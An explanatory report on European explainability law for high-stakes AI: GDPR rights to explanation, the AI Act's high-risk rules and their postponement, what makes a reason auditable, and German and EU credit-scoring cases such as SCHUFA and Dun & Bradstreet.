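# Explainability requirements for high-stakes AI in Europe: what it means for a model to give auditable reasons for its outputs

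## Opaque models, high-stakes decisions and the rules that apply to them

Explainability requirements oblige those who build or use an automated system to be able to give reasons for its outputs. In Europe they come mainly from two European Union laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of information about identifiable people, and the AI Act, which governs the sale and use of artificial intelligence. They matter most when an output affects someone's livelihood, as in decisions about loans, jobs or public benefits. According to the European Commission's public overview of the law, *AI Act*, one reason for regulating AI is that often nobody can find out why a system made a decision or prediction. This makes it hard to judge whether an employer or a benefits office has treated someone unfairly.

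### From features to an output

A model here is a mathematical function fitted to past cases. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe how such models are usually used to make decisions about people. Each person enters the model as a row of numbers x, one for each feature (an item of input information such as age, income or blood pressure). The model f turns x into a score f(x), for instance the probability that the person will repay a loan. A threshold t then turns the score into a decision, so the applicant gets the loan if f(x) is at least t.

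The easiest f to follow is a short points score. Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 300 points, adds 2 points for each €1,000 of yearly income, adds 5 for each year in the current job, takes off 20 for each credit enquiry in the past six months, and lends to anyone who reaches 380. An applicant who earns €40,000, has held the same job for four years and has three recent enquiries scores 300 + 80 + 20 − 60 = 340, and the lender refuses. Anyone with the scoring sheet can see that the enquiries took off 60 points, and that with one enquiry instead of three the score would have been exactly 380. The sheet is easy to read partly because it is short and partly because each feature counts the same for everybody, so an enquiry takes off 20 points whatever the applicant earns.

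A neural network lacks that second property. It consists of units arranged in layers. In a common design, each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and the last unit produces the score. The weights are set by training, not chosen by a person. Training starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly runs past cases through the network, compares each score with what really happened, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

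Even a network with two units in its only inner layer shows what changes. Let x₁ be yearly income in tens of thousands of euros and x₂ the number of recent enquiries, and suppose that training has produced these units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 6)

score = 3h₁ − 2h₂, with a loan for any score of 5 or more

An applicant with an income of €40,000 and one enquiry gets h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, so the score is 6 and the lender approves the loan. Another €10,000 of income would raise the score to 9. A second applicant has the same income but four enquiries, which gives h₁ = 0, h₂ = 2 and a score of −4. For this applicant, another €10,000 would lower the score to −6. Income has a weight of 1 in both units, but a reader can't tell from either weight alone whether earning more helps. That depends on which units are active for the applicant, which depends on all the other features.

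With two units, a patient reader can still work this out by hand. A modest network with 20 features and two inner layers of 100 units each has 12,301 learned numbers, and large language models have many billions. An outsider with full access to such a network can rerun the calculation and get exactly the same score, but will see only a long list of multiplications. No unit is labelled "insecure job", for example, and nothing in the list shows which steps the applicant would have got the loan without. A model is opaque if a competent person cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even with full access to it.

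A model can be opaque even when nothing about it is secret. If a lender hides its points sheet, publishing the sheet would solve the problem, but publishing a neural network's 12,301 weights would not explain its decisions. Random forests can be opaque too. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features, and any single tree may be quite readable. Günther and colleagues draw a forest whose border between the two outcomes is so jagged that a person who crosses it and keeps moving in the same direction ends up back on the wrong side. They allow that a bank may be unlikely to use such an odd function, but they worry that the applicant cannot know whether it does.

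A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that someone applies to a finished model without changing it. The method may give each feature a number for its share in the output (an attribution), or it may state which change in the input would have changed the output (a counterfactual explanation). The lender with the neural network has to use such a method. Built-in explainability means designing the model so that a person can read the steps that compute the output as its reasons, as the lender with the points sheet can do with the sum.

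### Who wants reasons, and what for

The person a decision is about, whom the law calls the affected person, wants to know whether to contest it and what to do differently next time. In Günther and colleagues' example, a loan applicant asks whether earning more would be enough to get the loan. The answer can matter beyond that loan, because credit scores also govern access to housing, electricity and telecommunications. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) gives this as a reason European law treats credit scoring as high-risk.

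Staff who work with the system, such as loan officers, recruiters and doctors, want to know when to follow its output and when to overrule it. A supervisor, meaning a public authority with enforcement powers, wants to know whether the system complies with the law, usually across many cases. An auditor wants to test whether the builder's claims about the system are true. Before signing, a buyer wants to know what the system will do in the buyer's operations and whether the buyer can answer for it afterwards.

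These purposes require different information. The refused applicant needs a few sentences about one case, while an authority looking for discrimination needs access to records of thousands. Under the recently amended Article 77 of the AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can obtain documentation on a system through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Where necessary, that authority must request the documentation from the system's builder or user.

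### The GDPR and the AI Act

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and can cover any technique, from a points score based on paper rules to a neural network. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) tells companies that it remains fully applicable as soon as an AI system processes personal data. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies in addition. Its amended Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from two narrow provisions on the use of personal data, one for detecting bias and one for supervised trials. A bank that scores applicants with AI therefore has to satisfy both laws, and each gives the applicant some form of right to an explanation. The GDPR may also change. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, a briefing for the law firm DAC Beachcroft, reported in August that a draft regulation amending it was still before the European Parliament.

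The AI Act regulates uses of AI according to their risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and sets its strictest remaining duties for high-risk systems. For certain other systems, such as chatbots, it requires that people be informed, and it sets no specific duties for most AI. The Act usually regulates the whole system rather than the model inside it, a distinction that *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) treats as key to reading the Act. A lender's system, for example, would include the trained model and the software that feeds it data and delivers its output.

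A system can become high-risk through product safety law or through a list of uses. *Article 6*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives two conditions for the product route, both of which must be met. The system must be a product covered by the laws in Annex I or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against safety requirements. The Commission's examples include AI in robot-assisted surgery.

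Machinery also belonged to this group until July 2026, when the legislators moved it to a part of Annex I to which most of the Act does not directly apply. They instructed the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, so makers and buyers of factory equipment will meet many of these duties through machinery law.

The list of uses covers what this report calls stand-alone systems. It fills artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* and has eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The entries under each are specific:

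- In employment, the list covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, and also those that decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks on the basis of personal traits, or monitor performance.
- In credit, it covers systems that evaluate creditworthiness or set a credit score, but not those that detect financial fraud.
- In insurance, it covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals, in life and health insurance only.
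- In public benefits, it covers systems with which authorities judge eligibility, or grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim support. Such decisions can affect a person's livelihood and fundamental rights, the reason that the European Commission's *Essential Services* gives for including them.

These entries apply regardless of how the model works, so an AI system that scores credit is on the list whether its model is readable or opaque.

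A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions, for example that it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for an assessment. The provider decides whether the exception applies, and must document that decision and register the system. The exception never covers a system that profiles people. European law defines profiling broadly, as automated processing of personal data to evaluate such things as a person's economic situation, work performance or reliability. Credit scoring fits that definition closely, and so does most ranking of job candidates.

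Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as Kowalski summarises them, an AI system's risk class depends only on its intended purpose, so human involvement does not change it. The Act had set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for the guidelines; in August Kowalski expected the final text by the end of the year.

### Provider and deployer

The AI Act divides its duties between two main roles, provider and deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. If a software company sells a scoring system to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds a scoring system and runs it under its own name is both.

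Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on providers, as *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* notes. These include duties on technical documentation, transparency towards deployers and accuracy. Germany's federal network agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, summarises several of them in *High-risk AI systems*: a provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, train it on data that meet set quality criteria, and draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on sale.

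Article 86 of the Act gives a refused applicant a right to an explanation from the deployer, in this case the bank. But the software company, as the provider, is the one that knows how the model was built. If it supplied an opaque model and little else, the bank's staff may have no explanation to pass on.

### When the duties begin

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those duties. It is dated 8 July 2026 and has been in force since 27 July.

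| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for systems inside regulated products (Annex I) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

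The official reason for the delay is that many countries had not yet set up the competent authorities and the technical standards were late. A provider that follows those standards is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

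The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the obligations of providers and deployers. Article 86, which sets out the right to an explanation, is not in those sections, so it keeps the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

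The Act also exempts systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Under the European Union's amending regulation, if a single unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too, as long as the design stays the same. Public authorities cannot rely on this exemption after August 2030, but private lenders and employers have no end date. A bank could keep using an unaltered scoring system first sold in 2027 for as long as it liked, and a refused applicant would have to rely on the GDPR for an explanation.

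## What an auditable reason is

An auditable reason is a statement of why a system produced a particular output in a particular case, which an outsider can test against the system and reject if it is false. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who scored 340 on its points sheet. The bank could write: "Your three recent credit enquiries took off 60 points, and with one enquiry you would have reached the 380 you needed." Anyone with the sheet and the applicant's file can check that sum. If the bank instead sent a list of the features its system uses, a printout of the calculation, and a letter on why the refusal was prudent, the applicant could read all three and still not know why the system refused.

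### Causes, justifications, logs and descriptions

An auditable reason is a statement of the causes that made the difference between this outcome and the one the applicant wanted. A cause is anything that helped to produce the output, whether or not anyone mentions it. The enquiries, the power supply to the server and the clerk who typed in the application are all causes of the refusal. But the power supply contributed just as much to the approvals, so it does not belong in the reason.

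A justification consists of grounds that make a decision right or permissible, whether or not they caused it. The lender might justify the refusal by pointing out that people with three recent enquiries default more often than people with one. If true, this supports the refusal even if the enquiries had no effect on the score, so it can't show how the model produced the score.

A log might record that at 14:03, version 2.1 of the software received certain values and returned 340. An investigator needs such entries to establish which data and which version were in use, but they don't explain why the result was 340. A general description of the system, such as "The model uses income, time in the job and recent enquiries", is true of every applicant, including those who got the loan, so it doesn't explain why a particular applicant was refused.

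### The reason for which someone acted

Philosophers separate justification from explanation in human action too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes a normative reason, which favours an act, from a motivating reason, which the person took to favour the act and acted on. In one of its examples, a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. But the government may have introduced it because some ministers are shareholders in a maker of low-sugar drinks and stand to profit. In that case, reducing obesity would still be a good reason for the tax, but not the government's motivating reason.

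The philosopher Donald Davidson made the best-known case for treating such reasons as causes in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". In his theory, a person's reason for an act consists of a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind and a belief that this act is of that kind (Speaks, 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). For example, someone who flips a switch wants light and believes that the switch will provide it. If the light also alerts a burglar, the person had no reason for alerting the burglar, even though the same movement turned on the light and alerted the burglar.

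Davidson also claimed that the attitude and the belief cause the act. He saw no other way to account for the word "because". A person can have a reason for an act and perform it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". A loan officer may know about three recent enquiries that are good grounds for refusal, but refuse out of dislike for the applicant's surname.

A stated reason must do more than name a cause, as another of Davidson's examples shows. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of a companion on the rope and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought is so unnerving that the climber loses their grip. The wish and the belief caused the release, but the climber did not let go for that reason. Similarly, suppose that a bug in credit-scoring software makes any six-digit income spill over into the field for credit enquiries, and the score collapses. "Refused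 because of income" would name a real cause but mislead readers. The statement must also correctly describe how the income led to the refusal.

People also act on false beliefs, which is one argument for a third category, explanatory reasons. Othello kills Desdemona, falsely believing that she has been unfaithful. On a common view, her infidelity cannot explain the killing, because it never happened, but his belief in it can. Similarly, if a credit file shows three enquiries and the applicant made only one, the entry in the file explains the refusal. So the bank should write "your file recorded three enquiries". That remains true even if the entry is wrong, and the applicant learns what to correct.

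### Whether a model can have reasons

Normative reasons apply to what the bank does, so they raise no difficulty here. For example, three recent credit enquiries may favour a refusal whatever the model computes. A motivating reason requires someone who takes a consideration to favour an act, and philosophers disagree about whether a model can ever do this.

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that current explanation methods do not reveal a model's reasons under either of the two main kinds of theory about reasons. If reasons are causes, as Davidson held, it is unclear how an opaque model's internal states could amount to taking something as a reason. If giving a reason means showing a decision in a good light from the decision-maker's perspective, the decision-maker must have recognisable concerns and beliefs, and Graff holds that these models do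 not. Graff prefers to call the explanations causal, and warns that talk of reasons could lead users to rely on them too much. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, start from the premise that people use AI systems because the systems work so well for them, and argue, contrary to Graff, that it can be fitting to explain the outputs by the systems' own practical reasons.

There is a similar dispute about language models. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, holds that reasons do not guide the models' outputs and that the models do not own those outputs as commitments. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that current models arguably show some responsiveness to reasons, which requires only that a system could recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise, and act on it, in at least some alternative situation. Much depends on what counts as evidence. *Can AI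 systems have free will?* (2026) applies the philosopher Daniel Dennett's criterion that if it is useful to describe a system as having beliefs and goals, that is good evidence that it is an intentional agent. A credit-scoring network has a weak claim by that test, because assuming it wants to avoid losses predicts its scores no better than running it does.

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) asks whether explanations of AI should follow the model of motivating or of explanatory reasons. An audit can go ahead without settling this, because explanatory reasons are enough for it. High current explains why a fuse blew, even though the fuse had no motive. Davidson's "because" still applies, so the stated reason must be the one that actually produced the output. The intentions belong to people, such as the developer who chose the features and the bank manager who set the threshold. If a language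 model does have motives, what it writes about them needs testing like any other explanation.

### Six conditions

An auditable reason must be faithful: it must match what produced the output. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) divides faithfulness into three parts: the explanation names only features that influenced the output, leaves out only features that did not, and covers the model's full rationale. The small neural network turned down the applicant with an income of €40,000 and four enquiries. If the bank writes that the income was slightly too low, it is wrong, because slightly more income would have lowered the score. Income alone would have secured the loan only at €160,000. "With one enquiry instead of four, you would have scored 6 and got the loan" is true, but it leaves out the part that income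 played.

The statement must also be specific to the case. In *Nachvollziehbare KI*, a white paper for the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, Samek and Schmid (2025) distinguish local explanations of a single output from global explanations of a model's general behaviour. Suppose the bank tells this applicant that income is the most important feature across all its customers. That may be an accurate global explanation, but it doesn't explain a refusal that resulted from enquiries.

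Whether a statement is intelligible depends on the recipient. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that helps a representative member of a target group to understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. A table of attributions on a logarithmic scale may suit the bank's auditor but be useless to most applicants. According to Sovrano and colleagues, legal explanations need not be fully personal and may address a category such as the average customer. The recipient's goal also matters. In an example from *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), a listener who wants to build a Lego model of Hogwarts needs to hear how it was done. Similarly, advice on how to reapply is little help to an applicant who suspects discrimination and needs to know whether sex or ethnic origin played any part.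 A short letter can't cover everything, so the bank should at least state that other features also counted.

Stability means that the reason stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. If an income of €40,010 instead of €40,000 barely affects the calculation, but the main reason changes from enquiries to time in the job, the applicant can't rely on either reason. Deciding which changes are irrelevant is hard. Sovrano and colleagues include changes that don't alter the prediction, but that criterion is too broad on its own. On the points sheet, one applicant can reach 340 through a low income and another through many enquiries, and their reasons ought to differ. A change should count as relevant if it matters to how the model computes the score. If the model itself behaves erratically, a faithful explanation will also change abruptly.

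A reason is reproducible if running the same case again with the same model and method produces the same reason. LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, doesn't always do this. It feeds the model random variations of the case and fits a simple formula to the results, so two runs on one applicant may rank the features differently. Sovrano and colleagues give LIME 1 out of 5 for stability because of this randomness, based on published research rather than new tests. Fixing the random seed would make the ranking repeatable but no more correct. A reason also can't be reproduced if the provider retrains the model and deletes the old version.

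Finally, someone who does not trust the provider must be able to refute the statement if it is false. The statement must therefore be specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike "we considered your overall profile". Checking it also requires access to the model, because nobody else can challenge "with one enquiry you would have scored 6" if only the provider can run the model. The applicant need not have that access personally, as long as an independent auditor or a court-appointed expert does. Many accounts of explanation omit this condition. The definition that Leue and colleagues first propose refers only to understanding, so a clear and convincing falsehood could arguably satisfy it, and they go on to recommend adding correctness. For example, if a bank sends every refused applicant the sentence "your income was insufficient", the explanation is intelligible, stable and reproducible, but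 it could be false in every case.

### A full log, a bad ground and a good excuse

A log of every multiplication in a network with 12,301 weights would be faithful and specific to one case, and anyone with the model could reproduce it. But it wouldn't be an auditable reason, because no recipient could learn from it why the applicant was rejected. The log is still worth keeping, since an expert could use it to test a shorter statement.

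Suppose the bank truthfully reports that the applicant's postcode took off 45 points, enough to turn an approval into a refusal. That statement is an auditable reason, even though the ground may be indefensible because postcodes can stand in for ethnic origin. Sovrano and colleagues similarly hold that if a model discriminates, an explanation that correctly shows this is faithful. A definition that accepted only good grounds would exclude the explanations an applicant most needs in order to complain, and would give providers a motive to replace a bad reason with a better one.

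That replacement would be a justification written after the fact. An employee sees the refusal, looks through the file and writes that three recent enquiries suggest financial strain. The applicant did make three enquiries, and they may well suggest strain. But if the model would have refused with no enquiries at all, the letter is not faithful to the model. The problem is that the employee would have written the same letter whatever the model had computed, not that the letter came afterwards. Every post-hoc explanation comes after the model has been built, and some are accurate.

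### A judge's written reasons

Judges seem to be a counterexample. A court must give written reasons, which people regard as a model of accountability, yet nobody checks those reasons against the judge's actual thinking. German judges must keep their deliberations secret even after they leave office. An appeal court examines whether the written grounds support the result in fact and in law. If a judge disliked the defendant but wrote grounds that hold up, the judgment stands. German procedure deals with suspect motives separately, by allowing a party to apply for a judge's removal where there is reason to fear bias.

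A judge's written reasons justify the decision, but they cannot be audited as an account of what moved the judge. A reader can still test the justification against the statute and the evidence, because a judgment is supposed to follow from public rules. No public rule determines what the credit score should be for someone with an income of €40,000 and four credit enquiries. A scoring model is justified by how well it predicts across thousands of borrowers, so there is little to check in a single case except how the score was produced.

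*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that human and AI decisions are not equally opaque, because people who state reasons tend to adjust their later conduct to fit them. A judge who has written that late payment justifies ending a lease will find it awkward to hold the opposite next month. Text that a separate method produces about a finished model has no such effect on the model's next output. Whether people are nevertheless held to a lower standard than machines is a separate dispute.

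When courts use AI to prepare decisions, the people affected may need both kinds of reason. Samek and Schmid quote a German expert group that wants them to have access to the factors behind the system's recommendation, the weight of each factor, and the judge's or lawyer's grounds for following the recommendation or not.

### Begründung, Nachvollziehbarkeit and Erklärbarkeit

German has several words for reasons, and they don't correspond exactly to the English ones. *Begründung*, the legal word for the reasons that accompany a decision, can mean either the grounds that support the decision or the text that states them. Uwe Kischel's legal monograph on the subject begins with this ambiguity.

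The preferred term in the technical literature is *Nachvollziehbarkeit*, which roughly means that something can be followed or retraced. Samek and Schmid use it as the broad term for a system whose inner workings the relevant users can follow and whose outputs it can explain to them adequately. *Erklärbarkeit*, or explainability, contributes to this by showing how results came about and actively giving users reasons. It often relies on a method outside the model, and they caution that such explanations are not always faithful. *Interpretierbarkeit* refers to the model itself and comes close to built-in explainability. They note that researchers still define these terms differently. None of the definitions requires that a distrustful outsider be able to refute an explanation, so a contract that requires only a *nachvollziehbar* system doesn't settle whether an outsider must be able to do so.

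*Begründung* has firmer legal content. Section 39 of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act requires public authorities to include a statement of reasons with written and electronic administrative acts, which are binding decisions in individual cases, such as the refusal of a licence. The authority must state the essential factual and legal grounds that led it to its decision. If it had discretion, it should also disclose the considerations on which it based its use of that discretion. The parallel provision in Bavaria's procedure act, Art. 39 BayVwVfG (*Begründung des Verwaltungsakts*), has the same opening paragraph. Section 35 of Book X of the Social Code sets a similar rule for social benefits.

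Section 39 refers to the reasons that "moved" (*bewogen*) the authority to its decision, so as worded, a sound ground that played no part in the decision does not satisfy the duty. The duty is less strict in practice, because under section 45 an authority can supply missing reasons later, even during a court case.

Suppose an official refuses a business subsidy because a model returned a risk score of 0.31. The applicant can do little with that number. If the official simply followed the score, the facts that led the authority to refuse are arguably the features that produced the score, and the authority can report them only if someone can extract an auditable reason from the model.

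Section 39 exempts an authority from giving reasons where it grants an application and does not interfere with anyone else's rights. It also exempts decisions issued in large numbers or with automatic equipment, but only where the circumstances of the individual case do not call for reasons, so automation alone does not remove the duty. A separate section, 35a, in the federal text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz permits fully automated decisions only where other legislation allows them and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement.

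## What a person affected by a decision is entitled to be told

Section 39 applies only to public authorities. A private bank that refuses a loan, or a phone company that turns away a customer, has no general duty to say why. The applicant's right to information comes mainly from the GDPR and, since November 2026, from new rules on consumer credit.

### Articles 22 and 15(1)(h) of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the GDPR's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

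There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller (the organisation that determines why and how personal data are used), a law permits it and provides suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

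Article 15(1)(h) also gives a person subject to such a decision the right to ask the controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide the same information without being asked. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, and recitals guide interpretation but are not binding. Lawyers therefore disagreed for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

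Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a loan officer really decides, it does not apply, and the applicant may also lose the right to be told the logic involved. (Article 15(1)(h) grants that right "at least" for decisions under Article 22, which leaves other cases open.) According to *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), an order of the higher regional court in Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg), the human must have the information and competence to depart from the computer's result and may not simply adopt it. But the judges consider it enough if that person only picks out results that look implausible, so a bank could meet the standard even if its staff leave nearly every score unchanged.

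### When a score counts as a decision

Lenders often buy scores from a credit agency, which raises the question of who made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered it for SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

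The Court held that calculating the score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank were treated as making the decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain anything and the bank would have to explain a calculation that it generally knows nothing about.

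The judgment also made it uncertain whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. The Court reads Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it, so a score that lenders rely on heavily is prohibited unless one of the three exceptions applies. The German court thought only section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG), which covers the use of scores, could provide an exception, but it seriously doubted whether that section was compatible with EU law. The Court of Justice left that question to the German court.

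### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was not enough, and the ruling became final. The agency told her nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, considered the agency's duty fulfilled.

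She then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which found clear signs that the agency's information was false. It indicated very good credit standing, while the profile that had cost her the contract indicated the opposite. The court appointed an expert, who listed what the agency would have to disclose at a minimum:

- her personal data that had gone into the factors, such as date of birth, address and sex
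- the mathematical formula
- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The agency was also to give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, because most people could not use either to understand their own case.

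The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful to the process used. If the real profile differed from the one the agency had described, the agency must explain the difference. The Court also ruled out complexity as an excuse, so a lender cannot reply that its neural network is too complicated to explain.

The provisional English text says that the person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "how they have been used". So does the German text, as OLG Nürnberg quotes it, and German was the language of the case. A bare list of features would therefore not be enough.

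The Court suggested that a controller could tell the person how far a change in the data would have led to a different result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. It said the Vienna judges could find this sufficient, but did not make it a duty or say which data a controller should vary or by how much. A controller could therefore give an answer that is true but unhelpful. For example, a lender with the small neural network described earlier could tell the applicant with four enquiries that an income of €160,000 would have secured the loan, without ever mentioning the enquiries.

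The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must let the person check that it is true. The Court of Justice replied only that people can check the accuracy of their data through the general right of access. It did not adopt the expert's list of comparison scores or offer another way to test the explanation. The customer is entitled to a faithful account of what happened, but has to trust the agency's account unless a court or an authority investigates. Article 58 lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need for their work.

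### Trade secrets

Credit agencies usually object that their formula is a trade secret. Section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act generally excluded access to information that would endanger a business or trade secret. Dun & Bradstreet argued that certain information, in particular its calculation logic, should stay secret, according to the German data protection blog datenschutz-notizen. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion, because member states may not decide in advance how to weigh the competing interests.

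The judgment requires a controller to hand the information to the competent authority or court if the controller considers it secret or if the explanation would reveal other people's data. The authority or court then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the affected person may see.

This procedure could provide the independent check that an auditable reason requires, because someone outside the agency sees the system. But the Court requires the judge or official to balance interests, not to test whether the explanation is accurate, and few judges could test that without an expert.

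### The Bayreuth order

On 29 April 2025 a regional court in Bavaria turned the Court's suggestion into a precise instruction. One bank after another had refused the claimant in LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) consumer loans, typically of €2,500 to €3,000. Some gave no explanation, and others referred to her poor SCHUFA score. She told the court she felt like a leper, unable to get a loan, overdraw her account or pay in instalments.

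The order covers the scores that SCHUFA sent in reply to 19 enquiries between December 2022 and October 2023. For each score, SCHUFA must state the result, the probability it reported, and which of her stored data it used. It must also state how each item entered the calculation, and with what weight, by giving the score that would have resulted without that item. If removing any one of several similar items makes no difference, SCHUFA must group them and give the score without the group. Otherwise two unpaid bills could each appear to have no effect, because either one alone would lower the score as much as both.

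On the points sheet, the applicant with 340 points would learn that the score would have been 400 without the enquiries, 320 without the years in the job and 260 without the income. This differs from a counterfactual explanation because SCHUFA has to report on every item and so can't choose the variation that suits it, although the judges cite the Court's passage on varying the data. But the list doesn't include the threshold each bank applied, so the claimant can't tell from it which change would have got her a loan.

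The judges reasoned that this format helps people avoid behaviour that lowers their score. A mathematical derivation wouldn't help them, but it would be valuable to anyone interested in SCHUFA's secrets. The judges did not think an outsider could rebuild the system from such lists, and they suspected that SCHUFA's market position rests less on its software than on the many companies that regularly report data to it. SCHUFA had already announced it would provide comparable information in future.

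The court could apply Article 22 only if it found that the banks relied strongly on the scores. It presumed that they did because they paid for the scores, and left SCHUFA to prove otherwise. The judges reasoned that it would be highly unusual for staff in mass lending to re-examine a refusal individually. SCHUFA replied that its contracts forbid customers to process the score automatically, but it offered no evidence of how those customers actually decided. The claimant still had to show that a bank had turned her down on each occasion she listed, and the judges went through them with her.

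The court also awarded her €3,000 in damages because she felt powerless not knowing which of her data counted for or against her. It thought a lawful procedure would quite likely have ended in the same refusals. Most of her other requests failed, and she has to pay three quarters of the costs.

One of those requests was for an account of the calculation that she could verify. The list of scores is specific enough to prove wrong, but only by running SCHUFA's system, which the order doesn't give her access to. The judgment was not yet final when the court delivered it, though the court made it provisionally enforceable against security. It binds only the two parties.

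### Courts that require less

Eight weeks later the Nuremberg judges announced that they intended to dismiss a very similar claim. Their order precedes the final decision, and the published version omits the agency's name, but it describes the same kinds of score as in the Bayreuth case. The agency had reported the claimant to three banks as a "very critical risk" and put the probability that he would meet his obligations at 1.93 or 3.92 per cent. He had two payment defaults and an entry in the public register of debtors.

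The higher regional court in Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg) required the claimant to prove that the score was decisive. In its view, a poor score does not prove this, because banks also consider the defaults themselves, as well as income and assets, about which the agency has no information. The agency does not have to supply the missing evidence, the court reasoned, because it knows no more than the claimant about how its customers decide. The higher regional court in Munich had ruled the same way in February 2025. The regional court in Leipzig had ruled the opposite in May 2024, holding that the abstract danger of strong reliance on the score was enough. The Nuremberg court objected that this would leave little of the Court of Justice's test, since no agency can rule out that danger.

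That is a fair reading of the test, but it would require applicants to prove how a bank reached its decision before they could learn how the agency calculated the score. The Bayreuth presumption places that burden on the agency, which has contracts with the banks and can ask them.

The courts also differ on what the explanation must contain. The Nuremberg claimant had received a list of his data with graded labels, which rated his payment problems as an above-average risk, for example, and his use of credit as a well-below-average one. The judges considered this sufficient because it showed whether each factor had a neutral, positive, strongly positive, negative or strongly negative effect. They cited the higher regional court in Stuttgart, which requires only the principle of the calculation and not the formula. Such labels are easy to understand but hard to refute, because the claimant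 cannot tell from them how many points he lost for a default or whether settling it would have changed anything.

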